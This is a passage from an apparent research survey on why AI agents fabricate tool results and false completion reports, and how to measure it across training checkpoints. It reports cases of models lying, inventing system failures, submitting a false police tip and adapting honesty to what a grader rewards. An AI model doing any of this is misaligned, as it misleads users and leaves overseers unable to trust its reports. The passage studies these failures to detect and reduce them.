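They offer two other explanations. The model may be confused about how the policy's honesty rule applies here. Or the lie may be consistent with the policy, which lets a later instruction override an earlier one at the same level. A demand to test about 2,500 possible factors by hand might be so absurd that the model takes it as an invitation to pretend.

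To separate these explanations, they propose testing models given more compute during deliberative alignment. If the reward causes the lies, those models should lie more, because they are better at recognizing when a lie will go undetected and have had more training that reinforces lying. If confusion causes the lies, a larger model trained on the same policy should lie less. They propose no separate test for the idea that the policy permits the lie, but a developer could place the honesty rule above user instructions and see whether the lies stop.

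Halstead and Westover ran one comparison themselves, between o1 and o1-preview, after learning that OpenAI had left the reinforcement-learning stage of deliberative alignment out of o1-preview's training. They collected about 30 responses from each model to each of five versions of the prompt. By their counts, o1-preview lied in 61 of about 150 responses and o1 in 123 of 150. (The overall rates they state, 6.7% and 27%, do not match these counts.) o1 lied more often than o1-preview on every version of the prompt. They acknowledge that o1 may also have had more capabilities training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reinforcement-learning stage.

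Other evidence suggests that training models on a policy against scheming can reduce deception. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, versions of o3 and o4-mini learned through deliberative alignment to reason about such a policy before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI cautions that the models may have become better at recognizing tests. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that deliberative alignment generally teaches models to deceive. Halstead and Westover's argument is more plausible if limited to claims that the reward model cannot check.

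A model can become sensitive to what its grader rewards without policy training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from an o3 reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

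The models then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes the same pattern in a test where the model was pressured to falsify regulatory reports. Neither test measured invented tool results, but both support the idea that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what the grader rewards.

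### Amplifying a habit or creating one

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already sometimes does. A skeptic of the reward view can therefore argue that pretraining or fine-tuning created the habit of fabricating, and that the rewards only made it more frequent.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models new reasoning skills. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that the base models already had all the reasoning paths of the models trained from them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can combine simple skills into reasoning that the base model lacked, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the question as still debated. The answer matters less for fabrication, because a base model can already invent a tool result.

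In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied how common a behavior must be before training can pick it up, using small models trained from scratch on puzzle games. In these games a familiar tool usually works, but after repeated failures the player should switch to another. When the training games rarely showed the switch, reinforcement learning on the standard budget made the models switch even less often. With four to eight times the budget, the models learned to switch in 15 of 20 runs.

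The expected number of groups with at least one attempt that switched tools and won predicted success. About 35 such groups gave a 50% chance of learning the switch, and about 80 gave a 90% chance. If one rollout in a thousand contained a false report that passed, about 0.8% of groups of eight would include one, or about 80 in 10,000 groups. The thresholds are specific to the toy games, but the arithmetic shows how a long run could make a very rare habit common.

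Wang and colleagues trained two models by reinforcement learning with the same judge. The first, which came to claim compliance in 75.2% of its responses, had earlier learned by supervised fine-tuning from a teacher that had seen the scoring criteria and had instructions to maximize the score. The second had learned by matching the teacher's word probabilities on its own responses, and it claimed compliance in 1.7% of its responses after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning taught the first model to make these claims and that reinforcement learning strengthened the habit because the judge accepted the claims as evidence.

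The imitation and reward views can both be right, because a model can pick up a habit of fabrication from examples and the habit can then become common because a grader rewards it. A developer would then have to fix both the examples and the grader.

Honest reports, too, have to occur before training can reinforce them. In coding experiments by Feng and colleagues, directly rewarding the model for reporting failure made such reports more common as long as it still produced some. Once they had disappeared from its rollouts, there was nothing to reward. A developer would then have to restore honest reports first, for example by fine-tuning the model on examples of them.

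### Predictions of the reward view

If rewards are the main cause, the fabrication rate should rise from the checkpoint before reinforcement learning to the one after it, and keep rising while false reports are still rewarded. Honesty can drift widely when the reward doesn't depend on it, so a rise in a single run is weak evidence. The same rise in several runs that differ only in their random seeds would be much stronger evidence.

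The increase in fabrication should be largest for claims that the grader cannot check. An agent whose grader reads test logs but not emails should become more honest about tests than about emails. If fabrication increased equally in both, that would suggest another cause, or a habit that has spread beyond the tasks that rewarded it. Yin and colleagues found that reasoning training without tools also increases tool hallucination, which counts against the simple version of this prediction.

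Finally, fabrication should fall when training gives a larger reward for honestly reporting failure. OpenAI intended this effect when it trained GPT-5 with broken tools and rewarded the model for admitting the problem. The reward can also be too large. When Bottman and Oblomkov raised the reward for correctly identifying a buggy program to about three times the break-even level, their two code models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. An agent rewarded too much for admitting failure might likewise report failure on tasks it could have completed, so a test of this prediction has to measure false admissions of failure as well as false claims of success.

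## The view that the deployed setting provokes fabrication, and how to measure a comparable rate

The imitation and reward views attribute fabrication to training, while the deployment view attributes it to the situation the agent meets afterwards. On this view, a model that reports honestly in one setting will invent results in another. A developer who accepts this would fix the tools, prompt and harness before retraining the model.

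The view matters for measurement even to someone who rejects it. If the setting strongly affects the fabrication rate, two checkpoints tested in different settings can score differently for reasons unrelated to training.

### Nine ways to break a tool

RetryRealistic, the testbed in which Kaynar and colleagues deliberately broke tools, offers the most detailed evidence for the deployment view. Its agents have eight tools for working with real files, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of the 30 tasks needs two to seven tool calls and has a known correct answer, with an alternative route to it if the first fails.

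The researchers choose one call in each task, and the software makes it fail the first time the agent tries it. After a timeout, a network error or a locked database, a retry has a 50% chance of working. The other six faults persist through every retry. Some of the failures are genuine. For example, before a permission-denied run, the software removes all permissions from the file, so the operating system itself blocks access.

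Four agents attempted each task three times under every fault that applied to it, for a total of 525 runs per agent. A separate language model sorted the final answers into correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact) and honest failure, which includes giving no result. The table pools the results from all four agents.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
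| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Program exits with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

The partial-data fault cuts off a result without an error message, for example by returning half the rows of a table. Its true effect is probably larger than 38.3%, since the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, often because the result had only one row. If every fabrication came from the runs where data went missing, the rate in those runs would be about 56%.

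Different faults suit different tasks, so the table alone does not show that the returned content caused the difference in fabrication rates. A follow-up experiment is more convincing because the researchers broke the same call in 27 tasks and varied only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they got misleading partial data, 19.8% when they got a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when a message said the data was unavailable.

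Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model because it explains 1.6 times as much of the variance in fabrication. Both shares are small, at 6.1% for the fault and 3.8% for the model. The model's share follows from the four agents' fabrication rates of 25.9%, 18.7%, 5.5% and 19.0%, which have a variance of 0.00545. Agents fabricated in 17.3% of all runs, so the variance of the yes-or-no outcome is 0.173 × 0.827 = 0.143, and 0.00545/0.143 = 0.038. The remaining 90% or so of the variance comes from something else, such as the task, the particular pairing of model and fault, or chance.

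The ranking also depends heavily on one fault, partial data. The rates for the other eight faults run from 6.1% to 16.4%, a narrower spread than the one between the four agents. The results show that silently incomplete data is a strong trigger, but not that the setting generally matters more than the model.

### Trusting bad data and inventing data

Kaynar and colleagues found that, on persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, while those that retried it once or not at all fabricated in 20.7%. One might expect the opposite if agents fabricated mainly after repeated failures had used up most of their steps.

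They call their explanation "silent ingestion": the agent accepts faulty data without retrying or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on it. The type of fault explains part of the pattern in the retry counts, because when a result is truncated, the agent has no visible failure to prompt a retry. The researchers therefore also counted how often agents repeated the faulty call itself after it returned partial or malformed data. In 554 of 609 runs, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. Too few agents repeated it more often to show whether doing so would have helped.

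Silent ingestion counts as fabrication only under the researchers' broad definition, because the agent uses a real result, unlike an agent that states a bank balance after the bank's system refused the request.

Two attempted remedies affected these failures differently. One was a short instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value that no tool had returned. With this instruction, fabrication fell from about 15% to 6% after permission errors but went from 38% to 40% on partial data. An agent that has not noticed missing data has no reason to think the instruction applies.

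The other remedy was a monitor that checked the agent's answer against the tool outputs before the user saw it. If none of the answer's main values appeared in any output, the monitor sent the answer back to the agent for revision. It could also recompute sums and averages from the returned rows. A version that used only these code checks for the final answer reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.4% overall, but not on partial data, where the rate was 40.7%. The code checks can't catch a total computed from half the rows, because it agrees with the rows the agent received. The full monitor also used a language model to check that the answer addressed the original question. With it, the rate was 10.8% overall and 32.1% on partial data.

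A study that traces fabrication to training should count the two failures separately. Training could teach a model to report missing results without changing how often it relies on truncated data, and a pooled rate would then hide most of the improvement.

### Prompts that leave no honest answer

Prompts, like tools, can provoke fabrication. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) gave GPT-4o the role of a bank's billing agent and blocked the action it needed to help the customer. A second language model played the customer, who became increasingly frustrated. The researchers then made the prompt stricter in stages, most of which ruled out one honest alternative to fabrication.

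In the four mildest stages, the agent invented no system failures in 360 turns. It broke other rules instead, leaking data from its prompt 62 times and dropping its assigned character 26 times. In a later stage, the researchers removed the billing data and stopped the agent from breaking character. The agent then invented technical problems in 22 of 300 turns, such as a slow "hand-off" between a customer record system and a billing module that its prompt never mentioned. Once the prompt also blocked policy excuses and retractions, the count rose to 100 of 300.

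The prompt did more than remove the agent's other options, so this is not a clean case of a setting causing fabrication. Earlier stages had given the agent permission to offer plausible explanations and hinted at fabrication-like strategies, and the strictest stage included examples. The measure was also narrow, since the researchers counted no fabrications at a middle stage where the agent cited "audit restrictions" that did not exist. They tested only one model, and two of the eight longest sessions contained no fabrication under the same rules.

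Instructions can also lead a model to make a false statement even when they leave honest options open. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia police web form to claim that it had seen someone matching a description near the street named on a page about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic reported that the test had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, and that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

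### The same trigger with different agents

A trigger in the deployed setting does not explain why one model fabricates where another admits failure. The four agents in RetryRealistic faced the same tasks and faults. The last column of the table below is the fabricated share of each agent's failures, calculated from the other columns.

| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated share of failures |
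|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 found the correct answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. Models also differed in the experiment that varied what the broken call returned. When the call returned a message that the data was unavailable, DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated, but Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in 33% of runs. Returning partial data instead raised DeepSeek-V4's rate to 25% but Llama-3.1-8B's only to 37%.

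A defender of the deployment view can reply that these models had probably never practiced with broken tools. On this account, an agent trained only on working tools will do badly when one fails, and the real cause is the mismatch between training and use. This is plausible and fits OpenAI's decision to train GPT-5 with broken tools, but it makes the training environment part of the explanation.

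The two views predict different results across checkpoints. If the setting is the main cause, checkpoints from successive training stages should fabricate at similar rates under the same fault, and changing the fault should change the rate for all of them. A large rise between two checkpoints in an unchanged setting would be evidence against the setting as the main cause, as would a high rate in a setting with clear error messages and an explicit invitation to report failure.

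The fabricated share of failures matters here because training also makes models more capable. Suppose one checkpoint fails 60% of its tasks and fabricates in a third of those failures, and a later one fails 20% and fabricates in two thirds. The overall fabrication rate falls from 20% to about 13%, although the later model is twice as likely to fabricate when it fails. A study should report both the overall rate and the fabricated share of failures. Even the fabricated share is an imperfect comparison, because the tasks that a stronger model still fails are usually the harder ones.

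### Keeping the setting the same

Two checkpoints are comparable only if they are tested with the same prompt, tools, faults, sampling temperature and step limit. The harness has to be the same too, including details that seem unrelated to honesty. Gurram originally gave his agents the tools' names but not their parameter names. When he added the parameter names, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on runs without injected errors rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. A change of that size changes how many failures the model has to report.

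Developers often release a new model and a new harness together. They can separate the two effects by running both checkpoints in both harnesses. In a hypothetical example, the old checkpoint fabricates in 12% of runs in the old harness and 6% in the new one, while the new checkpoint fabricates in 10% and 5%, respectively. A developer who compared only the old and new releases would see a fall from 12% to 5% and might credit all of it to training. The four rates together show that most of the fall came from the harness. User complaints, such as the Claude Code reports about Opus 4.8, cannot separate the effects because users experience the model and harness together.

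Using the same harness for every checkpoint can still favor one of them. A model trained on structured tool calls may do badly in a harness that uses plain text, so a fair study would test each checkpoint in its usual format as well as in a shared one.

### No-tool probes

In a no-tool probe, the researcher asks the model for something it has no tool for, so any result the model claims to have obtained is false. The probe requires no sandbox and works on chat-only models as well as agents. SimpleToolHalluBench, the benchmark Yin and colleagues use, relies on this method.

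A model can legitimately answer "What would this program print?" by working out the output, whereas "Run this program and tell me what it prints" requires an action. Even with the second wording, a model may correctly predict the output of a simple program, so the grader should look for a claim to have run it. A better probe requires a value that no model could work out, such as a random number in a file. The grader should also distinguish a bare tool call from a call followed by an invented result, because a bare call may only show that the model is used to having the tool.

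The probe's main weakness is that it covers just one situation, in which the model has no tools. A model may have learned to say "I don't have access to a terminal" and still claim, at the end of a long coding session with a working terminal, that it ran tests it never ran. A low fabrication rate on no-tool probes is therefore weak evidence that a model's closing reports are accurate.

### Fault injection

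Fault injection covers the cases where the agent does have tools. The researcher chooses a call, replaces its true result with another, and compares the agent's final report with the record. To trace causes, a study should include at least a plain error, an empty result and a truncated one, since agents respond to them differently. It also needs runs with no fault, because a weak model will give some wrong answers even when every tool works.

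A fault affects a run only if the agent makes the tool call it targets. In 118 of RetryRealistic's 2,100 faulted runs, the agent never made that call. In Gurram's experiments, he replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong one, such as a different city. Gemini-2.0-Flash executed almost no tools, so there was rarely a call to corrupt, and his earlier analysis made it appear to reject 95% of these errors. It fabricated in about half of the runs he could verify. A checkpoint comparison should record how often the fault took effect and check for fabrication in the runs where it did not.

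An agent might also behave differently with simulated tools than with real ones. Gurram ran a pilot in which four OpenAI models attempted the same 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real web search, a Python interpreter, a calculator and file access. The pilot counted a confident answer without any successful tool call as fabrication. The fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference of −2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −5.6 to 1.2).

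He had decided in advance to treat the two conditions as equivalent if their rates differed by less than 10 points, and the overall results met that standard. Taken separately, GPT-4.1's results did not, with a rate 8.8 points lower on real tools. Most of the pairs with different outcomes had diverged before any tool ran, when the model either made a call or didn't, so much of the variation was probably chance. The pilot is evidence against large distortions, but a 10-point margin is too wide for a study meant to detect a three-point difference between checkpoints.

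Another problem is that a later checkpoint might behave differently because it recognizes the injected fault. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that newer models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that seem designed as tests. Recognizing a test can make a model's behavior better or worse. OpenAI found that models that often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production, which suggests that tests can rank models correctly even when the absolute rates don't match those in production.

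### Checking claims against the log

Fault injection and no-tool probes create situations where an agent might fabricate. A log check then shows whether it did. For the claim "I ran the tests and all 14 passed", the checker looks for a test command that ran, then for a result with 14 passes. If the command is missing, the agent claimed an action it never took. If the command ran but returned no such result, the agent invented the result.

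Gurram automated a simple version of this check. His rule marks a run as fabricated if the log contains no tool output and the final answer asserts an action or result that would have required a tool. It excludes refusals, statements of intent, empty answers and unfilled placeholders. He compared the rule with a language-model judge on 734 runs without a tool call. The judge also marked 96.4% of the runs that the rule marked as fabricated (precision), and the rule caught 66.3% of the runs that the judge marked (recall).

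Gurram treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because of these misses. The misses can also distort comparisons, since the rule misses more cases in some models than in others. GPT-3.5-Turbo fabricated in 18.0% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 14.5% according to the rule, compared with 23.0% and 14.5% according to the judge when placeholders are left out. The gap between the models grows from 3.5 to 8.5 points even though their behavior is the same. The judge's labels are also provisional, because Gurram has not yet compared them with human labels.

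The rule also ignores any run with at least one tool result, so it would miss an agent that reads a file and then invents a test run. Catching that requires matching individual claims to individual calls, which is hard. Another of Gurram's checks stopped the agent from answering if its answer contained a number that no tool had returned. It stopped GPT-4o-mini on 62 tasks, but without the check the model had answered only 24% of those tasks wrongly, compared with 56% of all tasks. The check had flagged list numbering and parts of dates, among other things.

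### When judges disagree

Many studies use a language model to judge what an agent did wrong, and the result depends on the question the judge is asked. Kaynar and colleagues gave two judges the same 216 runs. The judges agreed on 67% of the runs when they sorted them into behavior categories such as retry loops, drifting from the goal and fabrication, and on 94% when they compared each final answer with the known correct one and labeled it correct, fabricated or an honest failure.

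Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each judge assigned labels at random in its usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.58 for the behavior categories, which implies chance agreement of about 0.21, since (0.67 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21) = 0.58. It was 0.91 for answers compared with the known truth.

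High agreement does not guarantee accuracy, though. Gurram's three human annotators, who saw only task descriptions, agreed closely, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.877. But their majority disagreed with his automatic check in 18 cases, and the true tool outputs supported the check in 16 of them and the annotators in none.

The wording of the judge's prompt also matters. Gurram found that agreement with the annotators ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 across 17 combinations of judge and prompt. A study that compares checkpoints should therefore use the same judge and prompt for all of them, and regrade the old answers if either changes.

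### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher sends 200 no-tool probes to each of two checkpoints. The earlier one fabricates on 10 of them (5%) and the later one on 16 (8%). The usual approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference between two rates is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the observed rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of prompts. The square root is 0.0246, so the interval is 3 ± 4.8 points, or from −1.8 to 7.8. The later checkpoint could be much worse or slightly better. With 1,000 prompts each and the same rates, the interval shrinks to between 0.8 and 5.2 points, which excludes zero.

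This formula fails when a rate is close to zero. If a model never fabricates in the sample, the formula assigns it no uncertainty. Gurram uses Wilson intervals for single rates, which avoid this problem. GPT-4o fabricated in 0 of 50 runs, and its Wilson interval extends from 0% to 7.1%, so its true rate could still be 5%. Newcombe's method combines two Wilson intervals into an interval for the difference between two rates. For the 10 and 16 fabrications in the example, it gives an interval from −2.0 to 8.1 percentage points.

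To plan a study, the researcher also has to choose its power, the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. The number of prompts needed per checkpoint is approximately

n = (z<sub>α</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where z<sub>α</sub> is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and z<sub>β</sub> is 0.84 for 80% power. To tell 5% from 8%, this gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0736)/0.0009, or about 1,060 prompts for each checkpoint. The table shows how the number changes with the design, rounded to the nearest ten.

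| Design for telling 5% from 8% | Prompts per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 50% power | 520 |
| 80% power | 1,060 |
| 90% power | 1,410 |
| 80% power, with a check that misses a third of fabrications | 1,620 |
| 80% power, same prompts for both checkpoints, with overlapping failures | 600 |

RetryRealistic's 525 faulted runs per agent are enough to distinguish DeepSeek-V4 from the other three agents. If two agents' true fabrication rates were 5% and 8%, that many runs would detect the difference only about half the time. More runs are needed if the check misses a third of fabrications, because the observed difference then shrinks from three points to two.

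Using the same prompts for both checkpoints can reduce the requirement. The last row assumes that both checkpoints fabricate on the same 3% of prompts, the earlier one alone on another 2%, and the later one alone on another 5%. Only the prompts where the checkpoints differ count in the comparison, and there are fewer of them than if the failures were unrelated.

Writing new prompts is more informative than repeating a small set many times, because runs of the same prompt tend to end in the same way. If the correlation between two such runs is ρ, then m runs of each prompt reduce the effective sample size by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.2, ten runs each of 106 prompts give about as precise an estimate of a checkpoint's rate as one run each of 380 prompts. Some repetition is still useful for measuring noise. Gurram found that two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, a setting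 meant to remove randomness, differed on about 15% of labels.

Testing more prompts does not remove the variation between training runs that Feng and colleagues found. A thousand prompts can establish that two checkpoints differ, but attributing the difference to a training method requires several checkpoints trained with each method.

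## Comparing base, supervised and reinforcement-learned checkpoints

If fabrication comes from imitation, it should appear before reinforcement learning. If it comes from rewards, it should increase during that stage, and if it comes from the deployed setting, it should stay roughly constant. Testing one model's checkpoints in order is the obvious way to compare these explanations, but it is hard to give a base model and a finished agent the same test.

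### What the difference between two checkpoints measures

The researcher takes the checkpoints saved at the end of each stage, gives them identical probes and subtracts each fabrication rate F from the next. The differences add up to the total change:

F(RL) − F(base) = [F(SFT) − F(base)] + [F(DPO) − F(SFT)] + [F(RL) − F(DPO)]

In a hypothetical example, the fabrication rate is 20% for the base model, 12% after supervised fine-tuning, 15% after preference optimization and 24% after reinforcement learning. Someone who compared only the first and last checkpoints would see a rise of 4 percentage points and miss the 8-point drop from supervised fine-tuning and the rises of 3 and 9 points from the two later stages.

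Each difference estimates the effect of running one stage, with its particular data and settings, on the checkpoint that the earlier stages produced. The same stage may affect another checkpoint differently. For example, Wang and colleagues' two models claimed compliance at very different rates after reinforcement learning with the same judge, apparently because their earlier training differed. Comparing the checkpoints of only one of these models would have given a misleading account of what reinforcement learning does in general.

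For the same reason, the difference does not show what would happen if a developer skipped supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning would then start from different behavior and reinforce different things.

A training stage also combines many examples, so comparing the checkpoints before and after it does not show which of them caused a rise in fabrication. The supervised stage of Tülu 3, an openly documented model family, uses about 940,000 examples. Intermediate checkpoints can narrow down when the rise occurred, as when Yin and colleagues saw tool hallucination increase within a single reinforcement-learning run, but they do not identify the data responsible.

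Finally, most released lineages contain only one run of each stage. Honesty varied widely between Feng and colleagues' repeated runs, so a large difference between stages in a single lineage may not appear in a second run.

### Base models and chat formats

Developers train assistants on a chat template, which wraps each message in markers showing who is speaking. A base model has seen few or none of these markers. When a templated request asks it to run a program, it might add a second request, write both sides of the conversation or produce nonsense. None of this counts as fabrication, so the base model gets a low fabrication rate because it is unfamiliar with the template.

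The table shows hypothetical results for a no-tool probe. Three checkpoints received the same requests, both in a chat template and as a plain-text transcript. An answer is usable if it responds to the request at all. The fabrication rates are shares of all prompts.

| Checkpoint | Chat: usable | Chat: fabricated | Plain text: usable | Plain text: fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 15% | 6% | 85% | 34% |
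| SFT | 100% | 18% | 88% | 22% |
| RL | 100% | 20% | 96% | 24% |

Supervised fine-tuning appears to raise fabrication by 12 points in the chat template but lower it by 12 points in plain text. Testing each checkpoint in the format that suits it best, plain text for the base model and chat for the others, shows a fall of 16 points. The reinforcement-learning stage adds 2 points in either format.

Most of the apparent 12-point rise comes from the base model's failure to answer. Among usable answers, the fabrication rate falls from 40% for the base model in both formats to 18% (chat) and 25% (plain text) for the supervised checkpoint. This correction is imperfect because the 15% of templated prompts that the base model answered may be unusually easy, or especially likely to elicit invented results.

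A better remedy is to get the base model to answer more often, which researchers usually do by starting the prompt with a few solved examples (few-shot prompting). But if every example shows a request followed by a result, the model will tend to continue with another result, and the prompt will have caused the fabrication that the researcher wants to trace to pretraining. At least one example should show a tool failing and an honest report of the failure. The researcher should also vary the proportion of such examples to see how much the fabrication rate depends on it.

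Another option avoids free generation altogether. The researcher gives every checkpoint the same transcript, ending just before the closing report, and compares the probabilities of two fixed endings:

D = log p(false report) − log p(honest report)

If a checkpoint gives "All tests passed" a probability of 0.02 and "The tests did not run" a probability of 0.01, D is log 2, or about 0.69. A rise in D between checkpoints means that the false ending has become more likely relative to the true one. A model may give one ending a higher probability because of its wording, so a study would need many pairs of endings. D also compares only two sentences, whereas a deployed agent can produce any sentence.

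Even a successful base-model test does not isolate the effect of raw web text, because pretraining data can also contain assistant conversations and coding-agent logs. If it does, the base model has already been trained on examples of fabrication.

### When checkpoints reach different situations

If a base model never calls a tool, a fault-injection test cannot measure how often it misreports failed calls, and its fabrication rate after tool failures would be zero or undefined. The simplest fix is to have the model continue a transcript that already contains a tool call and an empty result.

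Later checkpoints are hard to compare with earlier ones because training changes the situations they reach during a task. A later checkpoint may find the right file and run the tests, while an earlier one never finds the file and has to report on work it didn't do. If the later checkpoint makes fewer false reports, it may be more honest, or it may only have had fewer failures to cover up. Counting fabrications as a share of failures helps, but the two checkpoints still fail on different tasks and after taking different steps.

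*Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) proposes checkpoint handoff, a method for separating these effects that needs no retraining. One checkpoint, the reacher, works on a task up to a set point. The software then restores the task exactly as the reacher left it, and a second checkpoint, the solver, takes over. Either a supervised or a reinforcement-learned checkpoint can fill each role, which gives four combinations.

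The experiment used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores such as putting a pencil on a shelf. The reacher handed over when it first reached a state exactly two actions from success. The software confirmed this distance by trying every available pair of actions, so neither checkpoint influenced which states counted as close. Each solver then had two actions to finish.

In rooms not seen in training, the reinforcement-learned checkpoint reached such a state in 82.5% of its 120 runs and the supervised one in 13.3%. In nearly all its failed runs, the supervised checkpoint repeated actions in a loop. When started from identical copies of the 115 states that either had reached, the reinforcement-learned solver finished 95.7% of the time and the supervised solver 56.5%. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model better at both reaching these states and finishing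 from them.

The next table gives the success rates over all runs, with a run that never reached a handoff state counted as a failure.

| Reacher | Supervised solver | Reinforcement-learned solver | Gain from switching solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.8% | 12.5% | 6.7 points |
| Reinforcement-learned | 48.3% | 79.2% | 30.8 points |

A better solver has little effect on the overall rate if few of the reacher's runs arrive at a point where the solver can finish them. Dropping the runs that never arrived changes what the comparison measures. When Liu and Qian dropped them, the difference between the two gains fell from about 24 points to −12.6, with a 95% interval from −45.8 to 22.7. Only 16 supervised runs remained, from six of the 30 tasks, compared with 99 reinforcement-learned runs from 28 tasks.

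### Applying handoffs to fabrication

Liu and Qian measured success rather than honesty, but their method would transfer easily to a study of fabrication, and one of their experiments is close to what such a study would need. It used the TravelPlanner benchmark, in which an agent looks up flights and hotels and then submits an itinerary. They cut each run just before the reacher's last output. The second checkpoint inherited every message, tool call and tool result, and had up to four more steps, including further tool calls, to produce the plan.

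For a coding agent, the researcher would cut each run just before the closing report, use the log to select runs in which no test had passed, and have each checkpoint write the report for those runs. The numbers below are made up and include only false claims about tests.

| Who did the work | Runs with no passing test | False reports in those runs, SFT reporter | False reports in those runs, RL reporter |
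|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 50% | 20% | 36% |
| RL checkpoint | 20% | 24% | 40% |

The handoff shows that, given the same history, the reinforcement-learned checkpoint is 16 points more likely than the supervised one to make a false report, whichever model wrote that history. An ordinary comparison, in which each checkpoint reports on its own work, hides this difference because the reinforcement-learned checkpoint gets the tests to pass more often. The supervised checkpoint fails the tests in 50% of runs and makes a false report in 20% of those, which is 10% of all runs. The reinforcement-learned checkpoint fails in only 20% of runs and makes a false report in 40% of those, which is 8% of all runs.

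The researcher can state how much each change contributes to the overall fall, but the amounts depend on which change comes first. Switching the reporter first raises the overall rate from 10% to 18%, and switching the worker then lowers it to 8%. Switching the worker first lowers the rate from 10% to 4.8%, and switching the reporter then raises it to 8%. A study should publish all four rates instead of reporting only one order.

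Preventing the reporting checkpoint from using tools isolates how it describes what has already happened, and the experiment then needs only a copy of the transcript. If tools are still available, an honest checkpoint can rerun the tests before reporting. This is closer to real use but requires restoring the files as well as the text. Liu and Qian replayed the recorded actions from the start of each task and checked that the resulting observations matched the originals. A coding task with network access might fail that check.

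A handed-over history can also cause problems that matter less for success rates. If the first checkpoint has already written that the tests passed when they did not, a second checkpoint that says so is repeating a false statement rather than inventing one. Those histories need to be counted separately. A model may also be less likely to accept work in an unfamiliar style than work in its own. Comparing the four combinations of checkpoint and history would reveal a large effect of this kind, because each checkpoint would behave differently on its own histories than on the other's.

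The balance between the two effects may vary with model size. On TravelPlanner, the smallest models (1.5 billion parameters) scored 14.4% with a supervised reacher and a reinforcement-learned solver, and 7.8% with the training methods swapped. At seven billion parameters, the first pairing scored 29.4% and the second 38.9%. All the models belong to the Qwen family, so even the success results may not hold for other model families.

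A handoff would also let researchers test whether a base model fabricates. The model could continue a plain-text transcript of another checkpoint's run by writing the report, without having to call a tool or plan a task itself.

### Confident errors at each stage of Tülu 3

The most detailed stage-by-stage figures concern factual questions. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models 22,267 questions from the trivia datasets PopQA and TriviaQA and counted wrong answers given with high confidence. They counted confidence as high when the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to its answer's tokens was at least 0.95. The models used no tools and made no claims about actions, so the results are only indirect evidence about agent fabrication.

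They tested four successive checkpoints of the eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1. In the last training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program marks each answer right or wrong. The last column of the table, calculated from their rates, shows how many of each checkpoint's confident answers were wrong.

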